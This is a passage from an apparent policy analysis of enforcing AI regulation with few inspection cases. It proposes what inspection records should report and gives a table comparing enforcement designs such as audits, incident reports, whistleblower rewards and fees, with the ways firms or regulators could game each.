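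The record should include how long cases take, since a fine deters less the later a company expects to pay it. Regulators could inflate their figures by counting a five-minute website check as an inspection, so the record should count website checks, document reviews and full evaluations separately. They could also close many small cases quickly while a large one waits for years, so the record should list how long each open case has lasted. It is safer to report results by group than to name companies, because a small developer that sees its name on this year's list may conclude that inspectors will not return soon.

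SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, of the incident and whistleblower reports it receives. These will show how much information reaches the state, but not how often officials check it.

The table compares the designs for a regulator that can finish only a few cases a year.

| Design | Does it work with few cases? | Does it bind small firms? | Can it be gamed? |
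|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a document by a deadline | Yes, if the regulator soon acts on missing documents | Yes, if the regulator knows which firms have the duty | Yes, with a vague document |
| Achieving an outcome | Poorly, because each failure needs an investigation | Only when a failure becomes known | Yes, by following guidance on paper |
| Proof before sale | Yes, for products on sale | Yes, but it may drive them out of the market | Yes, by mixing models or repeating tests |
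| Auditors that firms choose and pay | Poorly | Yes, but the cost is high for them | Yes, by hiring a lenient auditor |
| Auditors assigned, paid from a common fund and re-checked | Yes, because the regulator mainly checks auditors | Yes, if the fund covers the cost | Less easily, though a firm can change its model afterwards |
| Incident reports | Partly, because someone must verify them | Weakly, if they monitor little | Yes, by not looking for incidents |
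| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Yes, because one report can start a case | Weakly, because few people know what happened | Yes, by telling fewer employees |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, if victims can see the harm | Rarely, if they have no money | Yes, by hiding evidence or, for claimants, by bringing weak claims |
| Publicity | Yes, once the regulator has proved a serious violation | Only if customers or workers react | Yes, by negotiating a penalty below the cut-off |
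| Funding by fees | It pays for more cases | Yes, if the money also covers their inspection | Yes, by bargaining over the terms |
| Published inspection records | Only if the inspection rate is high enough to deter | Yes, if the figures cover them | Yes, by regulators that count easy checks |
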